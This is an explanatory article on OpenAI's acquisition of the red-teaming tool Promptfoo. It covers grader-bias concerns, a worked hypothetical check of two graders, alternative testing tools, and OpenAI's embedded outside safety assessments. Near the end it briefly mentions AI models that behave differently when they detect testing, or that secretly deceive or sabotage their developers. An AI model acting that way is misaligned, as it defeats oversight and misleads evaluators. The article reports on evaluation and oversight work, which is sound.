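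OpenAI could favour its own models by choosing a default grader that scores them too generously. It might do so unintentionally, since a model may give a higher score to a reply that resembles what it would have written. It could also prioritise work that benefits its models, by writing plugins for failures they already avoid or by fixing faults in the connections to rival models last. Ashley (2026), in *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises*, expected Frontier's commercial plans to test OpenAI's commitment to other providers. He advised companies that use Promptfoo with several providers to assess the risk of lock-in immediately.

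Another worry is that OpenAI could, in principle, learn where its competitors' models fail from the responses that Promptfoo's servers grade. In 2024, Promptfoo named Anthropic among the companies whose engineers used its program. OpenAI could also train its own models to resist the attacks that Promptfoo's servers generate, and they would then do better in Promptfoo scans than against unfamiliar attacks. Rivals can study the published code for the same purpose, but they can't inspect the attack models on OpenAI's servers.

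An unsigned essay by TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, compares the sale to conflicts of interest in finance. More than half of what Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was for work other than auditing. Issuers paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their debt, and the agencies' inflated ratings looked fine until 2008. According to TinyFish, commercial incentives gradually shaped what these firms examined, without anyone having to act in bad faith.

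The comparison with financial auditing is a useful warning, but it doesn't fit Promptfoo very well. Investors had to trust an auditor's opinion because they could not repeat the audit, whereas a Promptfoo user chooses the attacks, sees each response and can rerun the test with a different grader.

### The replies, and the evidence so far

The best answer to the critics is that anyone can read the published code and look for a rule that treats one provider's models differently. Users can also keep an older version, write their own attacks or replace the grader. However, nobody outside OpenAI can read the code and models on Promptfoo's servers, where many of the attacks come from, and these options do little to protect users who keep the default settings.

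OpenAI can also pay for the program's upkeep, even if Promptfoo's paid plans make little money. TinyFish argues that most teams skip red teaming because it takes place outside the software they normally use, so building the tests into Frontier would lead to more testing. Its essay gives no figures, but the argument is plausible. A company that uses the built-in tests will probably catch failures it would have missed with no tests, though it would still need another tool to check OpenAI's results.

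None of these critics describes a scan in which Promptfoo favoured an OpenAI model. *OpenAI Acquired the Auditor* and the pieces by Ashley and TinyFish all appeared within days of the announcement, before OpenAI had much chance to change anything, so their criticism is about incentives. Promptfoo's continued support for new Anthropic models is some evidence that OpenAI has not neglected its rivals, but it doesn't show whether the grading is fair. A better test would be to run versions of Promptfoo from before and after the sale on the same saved replies and compare the verdicts.

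Promptfoo can lose customers over a conflict of interest even if its results are fair. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* argues that the main risk is in purchasing decisions, since the program still works with all the major providers. A company that uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might prefer a supplier that none of them owns, even without proof of bias.

### Checking the grader

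Users can test for one kind of bias themselves. For example, a company choosing between model A, made by OpenAI, and model B, made by a rival, could send the same 500 saved attacks to both and keep the replies. It would use fixed attacks because a strategy that revises its attempts would send each model different text.

The first grader, also an OpenAI model, marks 30 of A's replies (6%) and 45 of B's (9%) as failures. The company then gives the same replies to a second grader, from a developer that made neither A nor B. This grader marks 40 of A's replies (8%) and 42 of B's (8.4%) as failures. The gap between the models shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.4.

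This doesn't show that the first grader was biased, because the second may be the one that is wrong. People have to read the replies on which the graders disagree, preferably without knowing which model wrote them. The totals alone don't give the number of disagreements, so suppose the individual verdicts look like this:

| Verdict | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders report a failure | 25 | 35 |
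| Only the first grader reports a failure | 5 | 10 |
| Only the second grader reports a failure | 15 | 7 |
| Both graders report a pass | 455 | 448 |

The reviewers have to read 37 of the 1,000 replies. Suppose they confirm 3 of the 5 failures that only the first grader reported for A, and 11 of the 15 that only the second reported. For B, they confirm 4 of the first grader's 10 and 5 of the second's 7. The corrected totals are 25 + 3 + 11 = 39 failures (7.8%) for A and 35 + 4 + 5 = 44 (8.8%) for B.

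Among the disputed replies, the first grader missed 11 real failures by A and 5 by B. It also wrongly failed 2 good replies from A and 6 from B. Both kinds of mistake helped A, so the company would have some evidence that this grader favors OpenAI's model. But the numbers are small, and a larger set of attacks might not show the same pattern. Even a clear pattern would not show that OpenAI intended the bias or that the bias began with the sale.

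The reviewers should also read a sample of the replies on which the graders agreed, since two models can make the same mistake. The check covers only the grading. If the attacks were chosen to suit model A, the comparison would be unfair even if both graders were perfectly accurate.

### Who owns the alternatives

A company that no longer trusts Promptfoo can switch to another tool, but a model developer may own that one too. The three open-source tools with the most GitHub stars in Agent Security Index's comparison are Promptfoo, NVIDIA's garak and Tencent's A.I.G, and all three owners develop AI models. *OpenAI Acquired the Auditor* recommends garak on the grounds that no model provider owns it, but NVIDIA develops the Nemotron models. NVIDIA does have less reason than OpenAI to favour one model, since it earns most of its money selling chips to many developers.

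| Tool | Owner | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Scanning a model for jailbreaks, prompt injection and data leaks |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Attacks over several turns, scripted by a security team |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute, a government body | General evaluations of models and agents |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich, a university | Measuring prompt-injection attacks on agents, and defences against them |

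PyRIT is an awkward alternative for anyone worried about OpenAI, because Microsoft, which develops it, is a major investor in OpenAI and sells its models. Inspect and AgentDojo have no such commercial tie. The UK institute that develops Inspect is part of a government with its own interests, but it doesn't sell a model that competes with the ones it tests.

These tools don't all do the same job. AgentDojo is a research benchmark, so a business can't simply run it on a customer-service chatbot and get a report like Promptfoo's. Its latest release was in October 2025. Inspect is better for general evaluations, and its latest release was on 7 November 2026, two days before Agent Security Index compared the tools. To replace Promptfoo, a company might need two of these tools and some programming to connect them.

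Businesses that would rather pay for a managed service have fewer standalone suppliers than before. Of the six commercial platforms that Agent Security Index compares, three have been sold or have agreed to a sale:

- Zscaler, a cloud security company, announced its purchase of SPLX on 3 November 2025.
- Anaconda, which distributes software for the Python programming language, announced its purchase of Enkrypt AI on 4 August 2026.
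- CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, agreed to buy Dreadnode on 3 November 2026, but had not completed the purchase six days later.

Mindgard, Adversa AI and Gray Swan were still independent companies on 9 November. They may find it harder to compete as larger firms add AI testing to the security products they already sell. Sacra's *Bundling Threatens Independent AI Security* gives the example of SentinelOne, which bought Prompt Security and can offer that company's product to its own existing customers. Central security teams often prefer fewer suppliers and a single invoice, even if the developers who run the tests would have chosen a specialist.

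Sacra lists SPLX as a neutral alternative to Promptfoo, even though Zscaler had announced it was buying SPLX. This makes sense if "neutral" means having no model to promote, since Zscaler has little reason to prefer OpenAI's models to Anthropic's. But a company that sells protection against attacks has a reason to report many failures. This is also true of standalone firms such as Adversa AI and Gray Swan, which sell both testing and protection. A buyer could therefore trust such a vendor's comparison of two models more readily than its advice on how much protection to buy.

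OpenAI may make more purchases like Promptfoo. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports that OpenAI has begun discussing a purchase of Trail of Bits, which finds and repairs security flaws in open-source programs.

### Outside assessment of OpenAI's own models

Companies use Promptfoo and its competitors mainly to test their own applications. A scan of a finished chatbot can reveal only a little about whether OpenAI's most advanced models are safe. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even testing the final version of a model shortly before release is not enough. Serious problems may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally, and may depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being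 tested.

On 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, planned to send six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
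- METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, would help monitor and debug training.

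These assessors need access that no Promptfoo user has, such as versions of a model saved during training and records from OpenAI's monitoring systems. They own their organisations but still depend on OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

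The assessors also have less freedom to publish than a developer using Promptfoo. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can see it in advance and ask for the removal of confidential information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain publicly how any redactions affect its conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's wishes for outside assessors, set out in September, included time to fix problems before publication.

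Critics have focused on how much access independent evaluators get. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

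By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and that discussions were continuing. Nightingale judged the access insufficient for Apollo to assess the claims it was supposed to. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

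The Promptfoo sale has little to do with this dispute. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early model versions since it launched GPT-4, long before it bought Promptfoo, and this work continued after the purchase. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that covered deception and sabotage. Transluce may use some of its own tools in its pilot, so it doesn't have to rely on a testing program that OpenAI owns.

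Owning an assessor would matter much more than owning Promptfoo. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role already looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it would have owned one of the four organisations it was presenting as outside assessors, and the public could not have checked Goodfire's work by rerunning the test.
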